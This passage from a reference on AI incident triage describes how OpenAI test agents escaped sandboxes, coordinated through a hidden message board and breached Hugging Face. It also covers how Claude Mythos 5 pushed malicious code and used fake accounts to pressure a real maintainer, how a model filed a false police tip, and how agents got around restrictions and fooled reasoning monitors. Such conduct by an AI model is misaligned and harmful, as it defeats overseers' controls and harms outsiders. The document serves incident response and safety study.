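Finally, some facts cannot be recovered because the logs never existed or somebody destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even compulsory reporting would leave gaps. One classification scheme used with the AIID accounts for this by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Responders could do the same in their notes so that nobody later mistakes an early guess for an established fact.

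### Missing events

The loss of Lemkin's database was recorded as an incident because he posted about it to a large audience and journalists reported it. A less well-known user might have restored a backup and told nobody. Databases that depend on press coverage miss most such cases, and the cases they miss differ systematically from those they include.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose agents cause ten dramatic failures a year, of which the press reports half, and 10,000 quiet anomalies, of which it reports one in 5,000. A database built from those reports would contain five dramatic failures and two quiet anomalies. Dramatic failures would appear two and a half times as common as quiet anomalies, when they were a thousand times rarer.

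Nobody knows the true reporting rates, so the counts can't be corrected. The available figures look skewed. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classed only 2% of the AIID's incidents as occurring before deployment, although developers run enormous numbers of tests. It also classed 51% as intentional, whereas IQT's study of media reports up to 2021 had found an attacker in only 5% of incidents. The two studies used different categories, and deepfake scams have certainly grown. But news editors have also become more interested in deepfakes, and we can't use the counts to separate growth in scams from growth in coverage.

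Trends have the same problem. The number of entries may rise because there are more failures, more people using AI, more reporters covering it or more editors adding records. The OECD observes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* therefore tracks 14 themes by their share of press coverage, which the monitor can measure.

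Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the AIID probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and that a lack of records doesn't show a lack of incidents. In aviation, pilots and controllers can report small errors through a confidential national system. Turri and Dzombak suggest that an anonymous route might bring in more AI reports.

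### Precedents, drills and groups of events

A team can use an entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) without knowing how common such events are. The well-documented Replit case alone proves that an agent can delete a live database during a code freeze. An engineer who wants to keep live data out of an agent's reach can cite it to a manager who thinks the danger is imaginary. In August 2026 the AIID published a case study on this kind of use, in which organisations match past incidents to their own uses of AI.

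The database also records what companies and authorities did after an incident. These records seem closer to a protocol, but they are uneven because they often depend on what a company chose to publish. The AI Incident Database gives the example of a Facebook statement about a manipulation network called The BL. It described how the company had contained and repaired the problem, but not how it would prevent another.

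Missing details matter less for a drill, because the organisers can make them up. They might tell the person on duty that an agent has just reported deleting a customer database and says recovery is impossible. They would then watch whether anyone withdraws the agent's access before talking to it, whether anyone checks the backups instead of believing the claim, and how long it takes to find someone allowed to restore them. The Replit case also supplies a rule worth writing down after one event: responders should never take an agent's word for whether its damage is reversible. Following the rule takes almost no effort, so it is worthwhile even if agents are rarely wrong.

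Databases can also group events that looked unique to the people involved. The editors of the Replit entry linked it to another incident from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. The site's automatic search for similar text was much less helpful, with suggestions that included a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube had banned by mistake. For now, such grouping seems to need a person who understands what the events have in common.

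Ezell and colleagues mention a third case, from 2024, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. In all three cases, an agent had enough access to do serious damage during an ordinary task. Together they support a broader trigger than any one of them would, such as "an agent must get a person's approval before it deletes live data or changes system settings". A deployer can't tell from the entries how often that trigger would interrupt harmless work, so it would need to search its own past logs to find out.

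## What happened at OpenAI when early anomalies were seen but not acted on?

Incident databases seldom record who first noticed an event or what they decided to do about it. OpenAI has published much of this information for one serious incident in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks.

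OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates. Almost everything known about who saw what comes from that report and the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents worked in sandboxes. Many had no permission to use the internet, and most were supposed to work without contact with other agents. But they could install software from an internal server running Artifactory, and many of them shared one login for it. They could also upload files to the server, so one agent could leave a file for another to read.

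### May: a request for a missing file

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent wrote in its reasoning that an answer was unlikely. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own, using the server as an improvised message board.

As far as anyone has disclosed, nobody at OpenAI saw the first note at the time, so nobody decided whether to act on it. To spot it, OpenAI would have needed a monitor that read the agents' reasoning or a person who looked through the server's files. Either might also have revealed that the task was broken. Supplying the missing file would have taken little effort and removed the agent's reason to ask for help.

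By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of what OpenAI calls "disallowed internet access". OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom it told, if anyone. The Stack reports that the company took no decisive action.

The quickest response would have been to message the security team and spend an hour or two finding out why a software server was full of notes. Pausing the affected training runs would probably have delayed research models by some days. But a pause may have been the most valuable option, because the model that later led the intrusion was trained while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI's later review found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one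 of that model's training runs. In some cases, training also rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to access. OpenAI could have fixed the server in late May, before much of this happened. By July, it also had a model that training had made more likely to look for other security gaps.

### 27 June: an alert during a hacking test

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator rights over the server. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

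OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. They may have thought a network scan was close to the assigned work, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, and nothing suggested that anyone outside the company was at risk. They also seem to have missed the administrator accounts that agents had created the day before, since OpenAI first mentions staff finding one on 5 July.

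Stopping the test would have caused fairly little disruption. No customer depended on it, and staff could have restarted it later. OpenAI went without its cybersecurity evaluations for about two days in early July anyway, which gives a rough idea of how disruptive a pause would have been. A pause would have given responders time to search the server properly, and they might then have found the administrator accounts eight days earlier. It would not, by itself, have closed the routes the agents were using.

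### 4 to 8 July: an outage and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it went down. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and WIRED points out that the company has not explained the delay. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes showing that agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter access. On 6 July they told the manufacturer about the flaw the agents had used.

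This was a quick and competent response to a compromised server. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed, although OpenAI's on-call staff had traced an alert to it eight days before. Dane Stuckey, who runs information security at OpenAI, later confirmed in a post quoted by WIRED that the company had not known about the agents' secret messages at that stage. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem.

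There was a small warning on 6 July, when, according to OpenAI's timeline, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. By that afternoon they had built a new message board, hiding messages in folder names.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI could instead have kept the evaluations off until someone explained why agents had taken over the server in the first place. It could also have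 restarted a small batch and had staff read the logs for two days. That would have had a good chance of catching the agents, since they got out again within about a day.

A longer pause would have delayed the evaluations by days, and perhaps a product release too, but the incident itself caused more disruption. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on the models it was preparing to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

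### 11 to 21 July: finding the culprit

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI knew. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit, and OpenAI, as a customer, contacted it the next day to ask whether its own data was affected.

At that point, searching for past traffic between the test environment and Hugging Face would have taken a few people perhaps an afternoon. The search is more obvious in hindsight, since staff believed then that those agents had no way onto the internet, though they had believed the same thing before 5 July.

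The alert that exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the server. At 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. If staff had stopped the runs before investigating, they would have lost an afternoon of testing but might have prevented the agents from reading those secrets.

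On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intruder, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The companies compared notes and concluded that they were probably investigating the same event, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. OpenAI did not finish shutting down the work using that family of models until 23 July, and staff found one more copy on 29 July.

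OpenAI would have missed the first two parts of public health's 7-1-7 target, which allow seven days for detection and one day for notification. Staff first saw the message board about two weeks after the first note. Six weeks later, the people running OpenAI's incident response still had not heard about it.

### Why did nobody stop it?

One explanation is that knowledge at OpenAI was split between teams. A research team may have known about the message board in May, the on-call responders knew in June, and the leaders did not know in July. This explains the restart on 7 July well, but it is a weaker explanation for 27 June, when the responders already knew the two most important facts (the message board and the movement through the network) and still let the run continue.

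OpenAI also treated the outage as an ordinary security fault. In July its staff closed the intruder's route, changed the credentials and restored the service, as a good security team does after a break-in. That might have been enough for a while with a human intruder, but the repairs did nothing about the impossible tasks, and the same models went straight back to work on them. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board.

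The on-call staff may also have had no category for what they saw. An agent that leaves notes for other agents has not stolen data, installed malware or crashed anything. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". An event without a category gets no severity level, so nobody has a duty to call anyone. The government definition of a control incident, which would cover the internet access and arguably the notes, did not appear until October. This explanation seems to fit the decision of 27 June best.

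Some critics think the causes were more basic. Mowshowitz argues in *What Happened* that the agents should never have been able to write to the server, let alone discover by accident that they could. WIRED notes that OpenAI had not used long-established isolation measures that might have prevented the attack. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. Better security would probably have turned several of these events into near misses, but weak security doesn't explain why people who saw the controls fail did so little about it.

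Pressure to release models might explain why early anomalies were not acted on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed executives months earlier about security during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Nothing published connects those emails to the advice of 27 June. Still, an on-call engineer who knew that management wanted to avoid delays would have had a reason to let a run continue, even if there had been a category for the event.

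### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI's technical report says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's summary, published the same day, uses "should have" instead, which admits a mistake rather than describing a missed opportunity.

Hindsight makes the sequence look clearer than it was. OpenAI has published the alerts that turned out to matter, but not the many others its staff must have dealt with that summer. Agents often cheat on tests, mostly through harmless shortcuts such as looking up an answer, and few people in May would have predicted an attack on another company. Stuckey wrote that the "investigative thesis of that day" was very different from what the company knows now.

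But staff did not have to predict the attack to act. OpenAI had already decided that these agents should not reach the internet, and the team in May saw them do it. It had designed most of its tests for agents working alone, and the responders in June found them working together. Both observations showed at the time that a control had failed, whatever happened next, so it is fairer to say that staff should have acted. They needed to judge what they saw against the original design rather than by how bad the consequences had been so far, which is also the usual defence against the normalisation of deviance.

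The case is weaker if the June responders did not really understand what they had found. OpenAI's investigators may have first used the phrase "message board" in August, for something their colleagues had described more vaguely in June. The original ticket would settle this, but OpenAI has not released it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains almost none of the employees' reasoning.

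### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood Research could not fill that gap because OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were outside the agreed scope of their work. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how the agents reasoned and collaborated, and whether they hid their actions.

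OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the start date as 7 July. METR gives 26 June in its own account, but adds that virtually every transcript the researchers read was from 7 July or later. The May warnings came before the review period. The June alert and the July outage fell within it, but the researchers had almost no transcripts from those days and no mandate to assess how staff had responded.

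The Decoder lists the access that METR thinks an investigation of this kind needs. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar events. In this case they obtained the following:

- They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.
- They received about 1,300 transcripts covering the vast majority of agents that used the main message board, though the fuller set arrived only for the last visit.
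- They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.
- They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, which was out of scope.

There was so much material that the researchers also had to have AI agents do most of the reading, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

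Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company responsible chose the investigators and decided what they could see, though they credit OpenAI for inviting anyone at all. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did from 8 to 13 July. The public still depends on OpenAI for information about the human decisions, and OpenAI has not always disclosed information promptly. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in much the same way. OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters reported it.

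### The protocol OpenAI announced

In August, OpenAI announced that it was adding a "misalignment escalation and response protocol" to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. Misalignment here means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. The protocol has four parts:

1. **Triggers based on severity.** A list will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each severity level requires. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls.
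2. **An escalation route.** The same route will apply whether a monitor or an employee notices the behaviour.
3. **Named owners.** The plan will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part.
4. **Decision rights.** It will set out who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

OpenAI is extending its monitors, which read agents' reasoning and actions, to more of its research, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something. The most severe alerts page security, safety and research staff at any hour. If those staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

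The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run. Under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. The events of the summer provide a rough test of the whole scheme:

| Event | Relevant rule | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet | Trigger for unauthorised coordination | Escalation, at a speed that depends on the severity level |
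| 27 June: responders trace an alert to the message board | Pause unless the alert is false | A pause, if the rule covers alerts from network tools |
| 7 July: evaluations restart | A named person approves the restart | Little, unless that person knows about the board |
| 19 July: an alert arrives at 12:03 UTC | Pause within 30 minutes | Runs stop at about 12:35, two hours before agents read the secrets |

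The condition in the second row could be important. OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule in connection with its reasoning monitors, but the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from other kinds of monitoring. A rule that applied only to reasoning monitors would not have covered any of these alerts.

The restart is the weakest part because, although naming someone to approve it is an improvement, OpenAI has not published what that person must check. A useful condition would be that someone has searched earlier alerts and reports about the same system, and can explain both why the agents behaved as they did and how they got through. On 7 July, that search would probably have turned up the alert of 27 June.

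OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI has studied this incident more closely than any other, and it had specifically improved the monitors' ability to find the behaviour involved when it went back through old records. The result therefore doesn't show how well they would catch a different kind of misbehaviour. In August, much of the protocol was still a plan, and it had no published severity levels.

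### When the tools refuse to read the evidence

While investigating the intrusion, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help analyse the attack logs. According to Tom's Hardware, it first tried two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai.

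METR's researchers ran into the same kind of obstacle. Filters meant to block hacking at first interfered with their use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to give them access without the filters. The researchers had the advantage of working inside OpenAI, which controlled the filters.

The refusals are understandable, since a model can't easily tell a victim's logs from an attacker's notes. But responders to an incident like this can't read everything themselves. Many of the agents' transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read each million tokens.

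An organisation can prepare for this at little cost. It can ask its AI supplier in advance for approved access to a model without those filters, and for a named contact who can turn on that access at night. It can also keep an open-weight model ready on its own hardware, so that logs containing passwords stay in-house. Either way, staff should try the model on a realistic sample of attack logs during a drill.

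## What did the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic do after finding unexpected agent actions?

On 28 July 2026, a month after OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to decide whether to stop one of its own. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven of them could break into a simulated network. Its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

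AISI's decision was easier in one respect, because its staff quickly found an action against a third party, while nothing on 27 June had suggested a problem outside OpenAI. But AISI also stopped every related evaluation without waiting to learn whether other runs had the same problem.

In 10 of the 122 runs, staff found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

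Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected Mythos 5 runs out of 43. No agent escaped a sandbox. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so the limit they broke was implicit.

### Replaying the attack

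Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were "personas", or invented characters in the exercise. One transcript could not show whether this was an honest mistake or whether the model would have attacked anyway. Labelling AISI's tests more clearly could prevent a repeat only if the mistake was honest.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used replay to investigate it for AISI:

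1. They started from a summary of the run. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The investigators made one for the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code.
2. They removed misleading wording, for example by changing "personas" to "people".
3. They added between zero and 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the maintainers were real people with no link to the exercise, and others that the model was on the live internet or that its targets were out of scope.
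4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI system made up realistic results for its actions. Nothing reached the real internet.
5. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

They ran 225 replays for each of ten models, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification. A replay counted as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

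About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to usually answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every replay. The investigators then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

A direct prohibition therefore worked much better than a description of the facts, but three attacks in 25 is far too many to rely on a prohibition alone. Operators usually put such a rule in the original instructions rather than in a summary, which might change the attack rate.

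Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

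Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Most often, models cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Every bad argument favoured continuing the attack. The investigators call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it because it helped models finish tasks, but they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

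This suggests that responders shouldn't dismiss an anomaly because the model wrote that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI figure that models indicated they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, even though that traffic was real work.

### What replay changed at Anthropic

Anthropic had already used the same method, which it calls resampling, on its own July incidents. When it disclosed them on 30 July, it called them closer to operational failures because the models had written that the internet was a simulation. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. In its replays, making it clearer that the environment was real had not meaningfully changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence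 was unambiguous.

Anthropic also replayed two other incidents, with different results. In one, an internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it worked out that its target was real. It kept attacking in most of the replays, so the good outcome may have been luck, and the original transcript alone could have misled a reader into trusting the model to stop. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 had known that it was attacking a real company but assumed it was allowed to. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore help a lot with Opus 4.7, but they would be a poor safeguard for Mythos 5.

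### From one event to a standing test

AISI also wanted to know whether the behaviour was specific to one test. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a broader evaluation with 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge started with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and the investigators counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
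|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit the text limit before finishing.

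AISI ran this test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) came out on 28 September, exactly two months after the Tor alert. In that time, AISI turned a single event into a test it could run on any new model.

### How far can the rates be trusted?

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of the original runs, tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated challenges, and continued the attack in every replay that lacked an explicit prohibition. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, the rate of severely harmful actions was roughly 80%.

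The rates differ mainly because the tests started from different points. AISI's replays began with the attack already under way, so they show whether the model would stop, while the original runs are better evidence of how often it would start. Even those runs were not independent, since some agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The gap is larger for newer models. Anthropic found harmful behaviour from Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 roughly 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in the table. To interpret a replay rate, a team needs to know where the replay began and what was counted.

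Models may also notice that a replay is artificial. They may then attack more freely than they would on the live internet because they think nothing is real, or hold back because they suspect their behaviour is being tested. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a behavioural test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

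XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether the newer models improved because they were trained better or because they recognised the test. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation, because adding more exercises in good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI says nobody can yet separate the two explanations. AISI's caution seems right, at least until somebody builds a scenario that the newer models don't recognise as a test.

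### Searching old records

A replay can't show whether the same thing has already happened unnoticed, so both organisations also searched for earlier cases. By early August, AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic's search was much larger. Its first scan had missed an incident from January, which staff found only because they were gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

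Finding the four known incidents is a sensible but weak check, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

A model used to search transcripts can also be misled by their contents. When Anthropic tested monitors that examine a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. One way to avoid this is to hide the reasoning from the model doing the search. In part of AISI's investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues asked a model to judge whether the evidence in 25 replays linked the maintainer to the exercise, and showed it only the actions and results.

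The definition used in a search matters as much as its size. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of milder events from evaluations and internal use, in four categories:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites, including the visa applications
- getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages

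A search for serious break-ins could easily miss most of these. In each category, the model typically hit a restriction and worked around it, a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence".

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

One of the October cases involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

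*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it, so no earlier than 18 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. It therefore took at least 62 days to discover the tip and at most 19 more to notify the police.

Going by those dates, nobody had discovered the tip when Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September. Either the search did not include the transcript, or Anthropic was not looking for anything so mild.

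*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable and complained that nobody had told them for months. In their statement, they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

The police had little chance of recognizing that the tip came from an AI system, since nothing suggests that it was marked that way and only Anthropic had the transcript. A one-sentence warning on the day of discovery would have let the police check their records, and the explanation could have followed later. If the tip had reached a detective, even a few days' delay could have mattered.

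### What each method can show

| Question | Replay | Look-back search |
|---|---|---|
| Has this happened before? | No | Yes, if the records survive and the search covers them |
| How often would it happen in this situation? | Yes, in a simulated version | Only if somebody also counts the runs in which nothing happened |
| What would make it less likely? | Yes, by changing one detail at a time | Only through comparisons between past cases |
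| Who outside needs to be told? | No | Yes |

Replaying the Philadelphia tip could have shown whether Haiku 4.5 would submit similar forms on other sites, or whether adding one instruction would stop it. The look-back search led to this particular police department, which a replay would not have done.

Neither method helps much with behaviour that nobody has thought of. Anthropic admits that before July it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Staff can't replay a situation or write a search for it until something draws their attention to it. At AISI, a general security alert about Tor did this, though nobody had designed the alert for monitoring agents.

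Both methods also leave doubt about what a model was trying to do. Anthropic looked at activity inside Mythos 5 for signs that its written statements differed from its internal state and found only weak evidence.

### Was it right to cut off the internet?

Anthropic judged that the October cases had had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic nevertheless suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

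There is a reasonable case that the suspension went too far. A spam filter had caught the police tip, and the State Department had processed none of the visa applications. AISI responded more narrowly to a more serious event. Its staff must now actively justify internet access for an evaluation, and it is building finer controls over what agents can reach. Tests without the live internet also reveal less about what a model could do with it, which is why AISI had allowed access. If developers replace the real web with simulations, newer models may recognise more often that they are being tested. The suspension also didn't cover internal use, where some of the October behaviour had occurred.

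Anthropic had good reason to doubt that it had found every case, since it had disclosed new ones on 30 July, 9 September and 9 October. Other organisations' safeguards had limited some of the harm, but the next website might not have a spam filter. A rule against submitting forms would have addressed only one of the four categories. A suspension covers all four, and the company can lift it in a day.

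The time it took to find the tip seems a better justification for stopping all the tests than the harm the tip did. If Anthropic had noticed the tip on 18 July, it could have paused and repaired that one test. Because such an event could go unnoticed for two months, the company could not know what was happening in other tests at that moment, so stopping them all was a sensible temporary measure.

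Removing access would be harder to justify as a permanent rule. The American swine influenza campaign of 1976 showed the danger of taking a broad measure without deciding when to review it. Anthropic could restore access one evaluation at a time, once staff have justified it and shown that a live monitor would stop the October cases. In September, Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its hacking incidents. A false murder tip involves no hacking, so the monitors would need a separate test on such cases.

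## How is a triage and escalation workflow written from one anomaly?

Cutting off the internet for every evaluation, as Anthropic did in October, is a blunt measure. A developer that already has a workflow for the kind of event in question can respond more narrowly, and it can draft that workflow from the first such event it sees. The steps below borrow from outbreak investigators and computer security teams:

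1. Record what happened before trying to explain it.
2. Preserve the logs, the model version and anything else that may change.
3. Name the broadest class of behaviour to which the event plausibly belongs.
4. Write a graded case definition for that class.
5. Set triggers and severity levels.
6. Name an owner, and say who may stop a run.
7. Fix the actions for the first hour.
8. State the conditions for resuming work.
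9. Set a date to revise or delete the rule.

The order of steps matters most at the start. The team saves logs before trying to explain the event, because logs disappear. It also chooses a class of events before writing a definition, because a definition written first tends to describe only the event the team has just seen.

The worked example below uses the note that an OpenAI agent left on an internal package server on 12 May 2026, asking other agents for a file. The example is this reference's own, not OpenAI's. It assumes that an engineer saw the note that day, although nobody did as far as OpenAI has disclosed. It was also written with knowledge of the outcome, a break-in at Hugging Face two months later, which no engineer could have known in May.

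### Recording and preserving the evidence

A good first record would be short: "An agent in a training run wrote a text file to the package server, asking any reader to upload a named protein database file. The agent needed that file for its task but could not reach it. Nobody had told the agent to contact anyone." The engineer should also write down what is still unknown, such as whether another agent has read the note and how many runs can write to the server.

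The title the engineer gives the ticket can decide who responds. A ticket called "broken task, missing file" will go to whoever maintains the tasks, and they will supply the file and close the ticket without telling the security team. If the title is "agents colluding", security staff may lock down the server and leave the task broken. "Agent wrote a note to other agents on the package server" leaves both explanations open.

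The record should also include the agent's written reasoning, identified as the agent's own text. According to OpenAI, the agent reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file. This is evidence of what the note was for, but it does not prove why the agent wrote it.

The engineer then copies the note, the server's access logs, the full transcript and the task's instructions. In a training run the model keeps changing, so "the model version" means a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at a particular moment. Developers often delete old checkpoints to save space, so someone has to make sure this one is kept.

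Because the agents shared a login, the server's log may not show which of them wrote which file, and the engineer would have to match times against transcripts. The first preparation on Saul's list is a catalogue of the accounts, keys and other identities that software uses. With that catalogue, the engineer would have known within minutes which runs could write to the server.

### How broad should the class be?

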